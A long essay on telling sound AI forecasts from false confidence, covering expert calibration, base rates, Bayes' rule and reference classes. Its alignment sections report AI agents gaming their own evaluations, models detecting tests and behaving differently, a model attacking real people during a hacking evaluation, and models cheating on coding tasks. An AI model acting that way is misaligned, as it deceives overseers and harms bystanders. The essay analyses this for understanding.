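Mitchell's doubts about intelligence without a body also look weaker. She argued that human intelligence is bound up with the body, emotions and a sense of self, and that it isn't clear these can be separated. That may be true of humanlike intelligence, but AI has not needed a body to prove theorems or to do a large share of freelance projects. She also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. No winter has arrived in the five years since, though she gave no deadline.

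Mitchell's warning about the names of benchmarks has held up much better, as Hong's test shows. So has her use of Moravec's paradox, since she listed complex mathematical problems among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Her claim about common sense is harder to judge. She wrote that nobody knew how to give machines a young child's grasp of space, time and cause. The lack of that grasp could explain the failures on almost 60% of the freelance projects, but so could something else.

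Several of her examples of overconfidence were forecasts whose dates hadn't yet come. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That date was too early if "human level" means matching people at everything, but the prediction looks far less foolish now than it did in 2021.

### Whether the same causes produce confident denials

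People may judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them, and so expect machines to see soon but to struggle with mathematics. When researchers at DeepMind described the game of Go as "one of the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked, "Challenging for whom?" In the 2024 survey, AI researchers expected machines to do every task better than people twelve years before they expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. That order makes some sense if you rank tasks by how few people can do them. But mathematics suits machines better than its difficulty for people suggests, because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and check a proof step by step.

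An elaborate theory of what machines lack can also mislead. Dreyfus thought that human skill depended on having a body, and by 1967 he was applying this idea to robots. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus argued nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was a hostile reader and may have overstated the argument. An engineer at Bell Labs built a ping-pong robot in the 1980s. Dreyfus also lost a game of chess to a program called MacHack, as a review of his book in *The New York Review of Books* points out. Papert made the opposite mistake at about the same time, when he thought that students could make major progress on computer vision in one summer.

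McDermott's complaint about names applies to unflattering ones too. Calling a language model "just statistics" is no more evidence of its limits than labeling a loop "UNDERSTAND" is evidence of a program's abilities. The critic and the programmer would both have to predict what the system will do on a particular task and then test it.

Doubters can commit the first-step fallacy in reverse by treating an early failure as final. People who still cite the 19% slowdown as proof that AI can't help experienced programmers make this mistake, since METR itself thought by February 2026 that the tools were probably speeding these programmers up.

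## How to tell a hard problem from one that breeds false confidence

People who expect too much of AI and people who expect too little can be equally sure of themselves, so a confident tone doesn't help anyone choose between them. Research on expertise is more useful because it gives a fair idea of which kinds of work teach people to judge well and which only make them feel that they do, though it can't show whether a particular expert is right.

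### When experts deserve trust

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often make good decisions under pressure after considering a single option. Daniel Kahneman studied mistakes, including his own. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how each would turn out. Reports from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their views for a 2009 article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the situation contains cues that predict the outcome and the person has had enough practice to learn them.

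Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They met both conditions for learning this skill: infections produce early signs, and nurses see many infants and soon find out which of them were ill. Stock traders get at least as much practice, but they have almost nothing to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

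Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used a similar idea to explain why psychologists disagreed about how good experts are. Those who studied experts such as physicists were impressed, while those who studied clinical psychologists were not. His review found expertise among astronomers, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think that skill varies by task like this in most professions. So being excellent at training AI models doesn't show that a researcher has any skill at forecasting what models will do in ten years.

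Experts usually can't tell by feel whether a judgment draws on long practice or on a crude shortcut, because a single answer comes to mind either way. Kahneman and Klein add that people's confidence depends more on how consistent their evidence is than on how good it is, so a few weak reports that repeat one another can make someone very confident.

### Tetlock's political forecasters

The best-known test of experts' long-range forecasts is in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated how likely something was to stay about the same, go up or go down. On average, they did worse than if they had given each outcome a one-third chance. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible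 happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. They were no better in their own specialties than outside them. When they were wrong, many said they had almost been right or had only been off on the timing.

Tetlock's experts were partly responsible for their failure. Simple formulas that extended recent trends beat them, so there was some regularity to find. Tetlock also found that people who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better than people who fitted everything into one big theory. The big theorists did worst on long-term forecasts in their own fields, where they had the most material for a convincing story. Kahneman and Klein go further than the data when they take the experts' failure as proof that the task is impossible. They argue that history depends on accidents, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized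 eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

### Why weather forecasters are well calibrated

Weather forecasters have nearly every advantage that Tetlock's experts lacked. The atmosphere is fairly predictable a day ahead, and computer models give forecasters a sensible starting point. They also get daily feedback that is clear enough to stop them from excusing a wrong forecast as almost right. Predictability matters as much as the speed of feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

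Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on fifty days in a year. If she is well calibrated, it will rain on 35 of them, give or take about three. If it rains on only 25, she will know by the end of the year that her forecasts are poorly calibrated. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts about AI, one after another, would need 500 years to collect the same evidence. He could make fifty at once, but forecasts about the same technology tend to be wrong together, so they would provide less evidence.

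Daily feedback corrects overconfidence only if people also write down their probabilities and look at their scores. Glenn Brier's forecaster saw the weather every day and was still much too sure of rain. The skill people gain is also narrow. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and ordinary rain than hail.

### Five questions about a problem

These findings suggest five things to ask before trusting confident people on a subject:

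1. Did anyone define the finish line in advance?
2. Can someone else check a proposed solution cheaply?
3. Do errors show up quickly?
4. Has anyone solved similar problems before?
5. Does the claimant pay for being wrong?

A "no" makes it easier for people to stay wrong about the problem, though it doesn't necessarily make the problem harder to solve. The questions are a rule of thumb drawn from studies of individual judgment, and each can mislead.

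Defining success in advance stops people from changing the standard later or disputing the result. It exposes false confidence but doesn't prevent it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest hacking test. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the OpenAI model got in on its first try and then succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI misjudged how long the test would last even though it had designed the test and knew exactly what would count as success.

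Quick checks help because many problems are easier to check than to solve. Few people can quickly name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everybody accepts "sky" once they hear it. However, the checks only help if people do them. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. Checking this takes a few seconds, yet Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities like Harvard and MIT gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. It is much safer to have someone other than the person who had the idea check it.

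Quick feedback usually corrects mistakes, but it can also reinforce them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on questions that resemble the test, a high score is encouraging but is poor evidence of the model's general ability.

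Earlier solutions to similar problems give people methods to borrow and show where the difficulties lie. But it's often unclear which problems are similar. Some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who had treated only adults might be confidently wrong. Driverless cars' success in a desert race proved a poor guide to how they would do in cities. Doubters can make the same mistake in the other direction, since the lack of an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem by 2025 was fairly weak evidence about what AI would do in 2026.

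Penalties for mistakes give people a reason to be careful, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Traders often lose money on bad guesses without learning to predict share prices, and John McCarthy lost his bet on computer chess. Penalties also tend to be harsher for some mistakes than for others. A startup that promises too little may never attract investors, so it has a reason to promise too much and risk disappointing them in five years.

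Four examples show how the questions separate difficulty from the risk of false confidence:

| | Building a star | Tomorrow's rain | A stated theorem with a computer-checked proof | Human-level AI by a given date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line set in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Cheap check by someone else | Yes, by looking | Yes | Yes, by running the checker | No agreed test |
| Errors show up quickly | Nobody has tried | By the next day | Usually within hours | After years |
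| Similar problems solved before | No | Every day | Often | Only narrower ones |
| Claimant pays | There are no claimants | Yes, in a daily score | Yes, in reputation | Seldom |

The rain forecast and the theorem can be checked equally well, even though mathematicians may have failed for a century to prove the theorem. Once the formal proof has been checked, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

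Stars and human-level AI both lack precedents, but only AI has a history of broken promises. An important reason seems to be that human-level AI has no agreed definition. Nobody could mistake a cloud of hydrogen for a nearly finished star, but an enthusiast can find a definition of human-level AI that a chatbot already meets, and a doubter can find one that no machine will ever meet. This strengthens Yudkowsky's argument about the star. People may easily think they understand intelligence partly because so little corrects them.

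### OpenAI's four-year plan for alignment

Alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, does badly on all five questions. The definition of success has to cover situations nobody has foreseen. Checking a solution is hard because a system can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. The worst errors may appear only after the system is in use. Nobody has ever had to control a machine more capable than its overseers. Scandals do hurt companies, but delaying a release hurts them too.

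In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the work on aligning stronger systems.

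This progress claim was better than most. The announcement included a deadline, a caveat that success was not guaranteed, and a description of what would count as success. One criterion was convincing other researchers in machine learning and safety, which is still imprecise because those researchers disagree with one another a great deal.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the group and moved its remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the fifth of computing power it was promised.

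The four years run until July 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed yet, although OpenAI no longer has a team of that name working on it. In June 2026 Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued that people need better alignment techniques before they can be confident about AI that improves itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that December, says more bluntly that alignment is not solved. Recent incidents are enough to support that claim, but a prediction that nobody will ever solve alignment would need far stronger evidence. That prediction does as badly on the five questions as the original promise.

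### Ten failures in small models

After OpenAI's team disbanded, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a version of its idea for an automated alignment researcher at Anthropic, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one chip.

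Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the scores on the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root, so an agent could not make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on the others. For example, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

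The agents improved the models on all ten failures, and their top-ranked methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

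Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison flatters the agents in three ways:

- The human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal, but they never saw a result and could not revise anything. The agents could keep trying.
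- On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.
- The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about two points, the highest would look about five points better than it was.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the cheats became a reported result, and the hidden benchmark and the audits make it unlikely that the improvement isn't real. There is good reason to believe the narrow claim about these ten failures, because the goal was clear, the checks were easy to run and errors showed up within the hour.

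### TASTE and the choice of what to try

Much of alignment research has no built-in score, so someone has to judge which projects are worth months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do that. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept the ratings that researchers felt strongly about and built 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points.

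The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would typically score within about five points of 50%, and even the best model's score is only about twice that far from 50%. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how neatly a proposal answers its question.

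Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The margins of error, about ten points either way, are too wide to rank the models. But even a score ten points above chance would leave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol well short of the researchers.

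The researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 53% before they talked. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only strong preferences, and reached 77% only for pairs with a large gap in ratings. So the benchmark consists of the cases where experts found it easiest to agree, and they still disagreed on almost a quarter of them. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might occasionally be right. A reader of the LessWrong forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

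*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using later research as the standard. Six models read papers published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose many of the same topics but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated those proposals below the real papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in chance of success. A reader who judged the AI proposals by how well they were written would therefore expect too much of them. Publication is also an imperfect standard, because the published projects had already held up when researchers carried them out.

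It may seem odd that Chen's agents did so well if models are this poor at choosing research. In one of their experiments, the agents did about as well with their own ideas as they did when they started from a human researcher's. But cheap tests make good judgment less necessary. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 2% chance of success. A researcher who makes 150 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt takes half a year and there is time for only three, the chance is about 6%. The same researcher, with the same taste, can therefore look brilliant or hopeless depending on how many attempts the problem allows. Quick progress on measurable failures doesn't show that slow, expensive questions will also be solved quickly.

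### Models that suspect a test

Even where alignment can be measured, the results are reliable only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. Many models now detect when they are probably being tested. AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening, so developers can rely less on monitoring to catch what the tests miss.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes every test. An unsafe one passes all the tests it recognizes and half of those it doesn't. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, its chance of passing any one of them is a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. By Bayes' rule, after the model passes ten independent tests the chance that it is unsafe is

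0.2 × ((1 + a)/2)¹⁰ / [0.2 × ((1 + a)/2)¹⁰ + 0.8]

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognizes | Chance it is unsafe after ten passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 20% |

Ten passes are very reassuring if the model recognizes none of the tests, but if it recognizes all of them, the passes provide no evidence and the tester is left with the original 20%.

Real models are unlikely to be this simple, and a model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic looked inside its Claude Mythos 5.2 model for signs that suspecting a test had affected a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. Without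 that estimate, nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. OpenAI also reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, along with a greater ability to evade monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Test awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones, because a model that suspects a test may behave well only for the test. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers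 recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

### Whether the measurable parts add up

Optimists argue that alignment will be solved piece by piece. Researchers turn each new failure into a benchmark, agents reduce the failure, and each generation of models helps align the next while the gap between them is still small. Chen and colleagues provide some support for this. Their agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, far larger than those in the main experiment. Training on a few benchmarks also helped on one the agents had never seen, which wouldn't have happened if every benchmark needed its own fix. And in the early success with Opus 4.8, a weaker model improved a slightly stronger one, which is the step the plan has to repeat.

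*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) gives the most developed reply. It assumes for the sake of argument that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything. Its concern is the final step, when somebody has to combine all the evidence into a probability that the next model is safe. No benchmark scores that judgment, and it isn't safe to test it by releasing a model that might be dangerous. Researchers therefore can't rely on the kind of trial and error that eventually corrected physicists about the ether.

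Adding up favorable results is also misleading if they share a weakness. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of giving a reassuring result about an unsafe model. If the studies are independent, the probability that all ten are reassuring is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rest on one false assumption that makes every result reassuring, the probability is at least 5%, thousands of times higher. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions. A large, consistent set of such studies would also be the kind of evidence that, according to Kahneman and Klein, makes people too confident.

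Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot than human errors. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Models will also make some mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, described a similar problem in a series of lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) summarize the problem by saying that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

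This reply is stronger as a warning than as a forecast, because Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often undetected errors occur, and human researchers make correlated mistakes too. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Chen's monitors found cheating in only 2.4% of attempts, but those tasks could be completed honestly, and the figure excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

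The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure, and they list unknown failures among the main dangers. The two sides disagree about how much success on measurable failures should reassure anyone about the rest, and both propose ways to find out. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of AI from what happened in earlier ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people have already solved but the agents haven't seen, and checking their judgment against the known answers. Either would give alignment researchers a scored record within months, closer to what weather forecasters have. But that record would cover only problems that people can check, and the optimists need it to hold for systems whose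 work is beyond human checking.

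## Using base rates and track records

Someone who can't check a claim directly can still ask how often similar claims have held up. This is usually hard to find out because people publish their successes and say little about their failures. An experiment at Google DeepMind is an exception, because the researchers counted what their system got wrong.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a week in December 2025 when they ran an AI agent on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, checked its own answers and passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded those:

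| Grade | Answers | Share of the 212 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 65% |
| Valid, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 | 24% |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | 6% |
| Right, and for the intended problem | 13 | 6% |

For five of the 13, the agent found a solution that was already published. For another four, it worked out an answer itself, but it turned out that people had found that answer before. Only four answers seem to be new, and two of those solve only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper by itself.

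An answer that the AI checker passed had about a 6% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being both right and new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against dividing 13 by 700 and calling the result the agent's success rate on open problems.

The 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the existing literature, and the 700 are problems the site labeled "open". That label meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. It covered many problems that nobody had tried and failed to solve.

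Claims of novelty also shrink with time. Feng and colleagues at one point thought nine of their answers were new, but further searches by experts ruled out five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved, matches a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate is only a starting point, and Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the chance that a claim is right to the chance that it is wrong. Thirteen right answers out of 212 give odds of 13 to 199.

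Write R for "the claim is right", W for "the claim is wrong" and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E), and the same formula with W in place of R. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

P(R | E) / P(W | E) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | W)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is right than if it is wrong.

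Suppose an expert reads one of the 212 answers and approves it. If she approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the odds that this answer is right are 13/199 × 19, or about 1.24 to 1, a 55% chance. Counting gives the same result. If she read all 212, she would approve about 12 of the 13 right answers and about 10 of the 199 wrong ones, so only a little over half of the answers she approved would be right.

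| Assumed check | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, starting at 6% | Chance of being right and new, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6% | 2% |
| Expert who passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones | 19 | 55% | 27% |
| Check 1,000 times likelier to pass a true claim | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |

The check rates are assumptions for this example, and the last column applies only to a check that looks for earlier solutions as well as mistakes. The accuracy of real experts is hard to measure. Five mathematicians graded the agent's original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the five still disagreed after debating it.

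Approval from a second expert with the same error rates would raise the chance from 55% to 96%, but only if she judged the answer independently. If she approved it because the first expert had, her approval would add almost nothing.

What a check tests also matters. A perfect logic checker, which accepts every valid argument and rejects every flawed one, would pass 63 of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, but only 13 of those 63 (21%) address the intended problem. That share is far lower than the expert with a 5% error rate achieves. A carefully written formal statement of the problem would prevent some of the misreadings, but not all, because in a few cases the website or Erdős himself had stated the problem wrongly.

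### Choosing the reference class

The arithmetic for base rates is easy, but choosing a reference class is a bigger weakness of the method, because most claims belong to many classes and nobody can prove which one to use.

When a prediction about AI comes from a source with no track record, one possible starting point is the AI Forecast Ledger. Another is the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. A third is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and an outside reader graded in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

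| Reference class | Forecasts graded | Fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Loud public predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger | 5 | 20% |
| Yearly predictions in the State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 69 | 48% |
| Kokotajlo's claims about 2022–2024 | 35 | 54% |

Counting partly right forecasts as half right would raise the State of AI Report's figure to 57%. Kokotajlo's figure also depends on how far ahead he was looking. He was fully right on seven of nine claims about 2022 but only seven of 16 about 2024.

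The choice of base rate matters even more for dates. Someone who starts from AI promises since 1956 will push a forecast back because so many deadlines were missed, while someone who starts from benchmark results since 2024 will bring it forward because most forecasters expected too little. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that just extended current trends did better than the typical forecaster, which favors using recent trends, at least over a few years. But two careful people can still use base rates and reach opposite conclusions about the same claim.

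### The argument over the outside view

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named two ways of forecasting in 1993. The inside view works from the details of the case, and the outside view works from how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* uses their example of a team designing a school curriculum, which came from Kahneman's own experience. His colleagues expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced of them about comparable teams and learned that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. Their project took eight years. The colleague had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when he made his estimate, an example of the planning fallacy.

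Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, showed that planners can make this a routine correction. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated, and roads 20% more. A planner with a $1 billion estimate for a railway can therefore start from $1.45 billion before considering why this railway might be different.

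Yudkowsky accepts evidence like this but thinks people apply it too broadly. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. Past essays are good evidence about the next one because it resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other.

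Forecasts about self-improving AI have no set of closely similar past cases to draw on. One LessWrong user put them in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which has an alleged success rate of zero. Robin Hanson compared them with past jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that anyone expecting business as usual will look foolish. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side picks the class that supports what it already believes and then treats the result as if the essay experiments supported it.

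Hanson (2005) had answered part of this years earlier in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. When Yudkowsky said on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to AI, Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful even if the cases aren't nearly identical. He suggested looking at past predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented. In the comments on Yudkowsky's later post, he added that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the categories are. He also objected, fairly, that he had kept arguing for years and wasn't trying to end the conversation.

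Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" does harm. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things he has heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias by gut feeling, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The research supports reference classes, but people also credit the other methods with that support because they share the name. He recommends that people drop the term and name the method they are using. One reviewer replied that people misuse the word "truth" too, and that it would be enough to ask a speaker what they mean. The two proposals have nearly the same effect in practice, since either way the speaker has to say which past cases they have in mind, and how many.

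Yudkowsky's barrel is the most useful test in this debate. The 212 graded answers are an excellent guide to a 213th from the same agent, a weaker guide to a different model's answers, and no guide to when AI will outdo people at everything. But Hanson is right that a loose comparison is better than none. If several plausible reference classes point the same way, their agreement is some evidence. If they give 20%, 48% and 54%, a reader can start somewhere in that range, treat the number as tentative, and rely mostly on evidence about the particular claim.

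### Noticing a stale base rate

The figures from the Gemini study describe one system in December 2025. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems more important than the ones in that study. Still using 2% as the starting estimate for a new claim would be a serious mistake, even though that figure was accurate when Feng and colleagues measured it.

A small sample of new cases can reveal a change like this. Suppose experts grade 20 passed answers from a newer model and find that five are right. If the old rate of 6% still applied, they would find five or more right answers in about 0.6% of such samples. So the old rate is probably out of date, unless somebody picked the 20 because they looked promising.

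A base rate summarizes what a particular process produced, so a new training method or a large increase in computing power can be a reason to doubt it even before any new results arrive. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, close to the estimate you would get from the record of human mathematicians alone. That record reflects how fast people solve such problems and contained almost no information about machines.

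A forecast can also go stale when its reasoning is sound. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, and how fast the supply of computation was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the current boom, but finds its central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. Calculations of this kind are very sensitive to the growth rate. If AI needs G times more effective computation than it has, and the supply grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

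ln G / ln g

Suppose, as an invented example, that the supply must grow a trillionfold to close the gap. If it triples every year, the wait is about 25 years. If it grows tenfold every year, the wait is 12. When the growth rate changes, a forecaster can update that number and keep the rest of the model.

Forecasters can also overreact to a fast year, which may be a fluke. In early 2025 Todd forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which was a reasonable way to start but would have been a mistake to continue as evidence for the faster trend came in. If he had thought the two trends equally likely, and a new result was four times as likely under the faster one, the odds of the faster trend would have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A second independent result of the same strength would have raised them to 16:1, or 94%. Two benchmark scores from the same new model would count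 for much less than two independent results.

### Turning a track record into a discount

When a forecaster has a track record, we can use it instead of the field's reputation to decide how much to discount their claims. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. In it, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this estimate to about 75%.

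The conversion is simple:

expected wait = forecast wait / pace

Twelve months in the scenario become 12/0.65, or about 18 months, at the first estimate and 12/0.75, or 16 months, at the second.

The average hides a lot of variation:

- **Software benchmark.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
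- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value.** The leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there by October.
- **Length of coding tasks.** Progress ran at 1.04 times the expected pace or 0.66 times, depending on which of two curves one uses. The graph the team first published contained an error.

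The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider that a worse measure. Depending on the figure used, progress forecast to take 12 months could take anywhere from 14 to 21. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason for some caution, but they published every prediction with its outcome, so anyone can redo the calculations.

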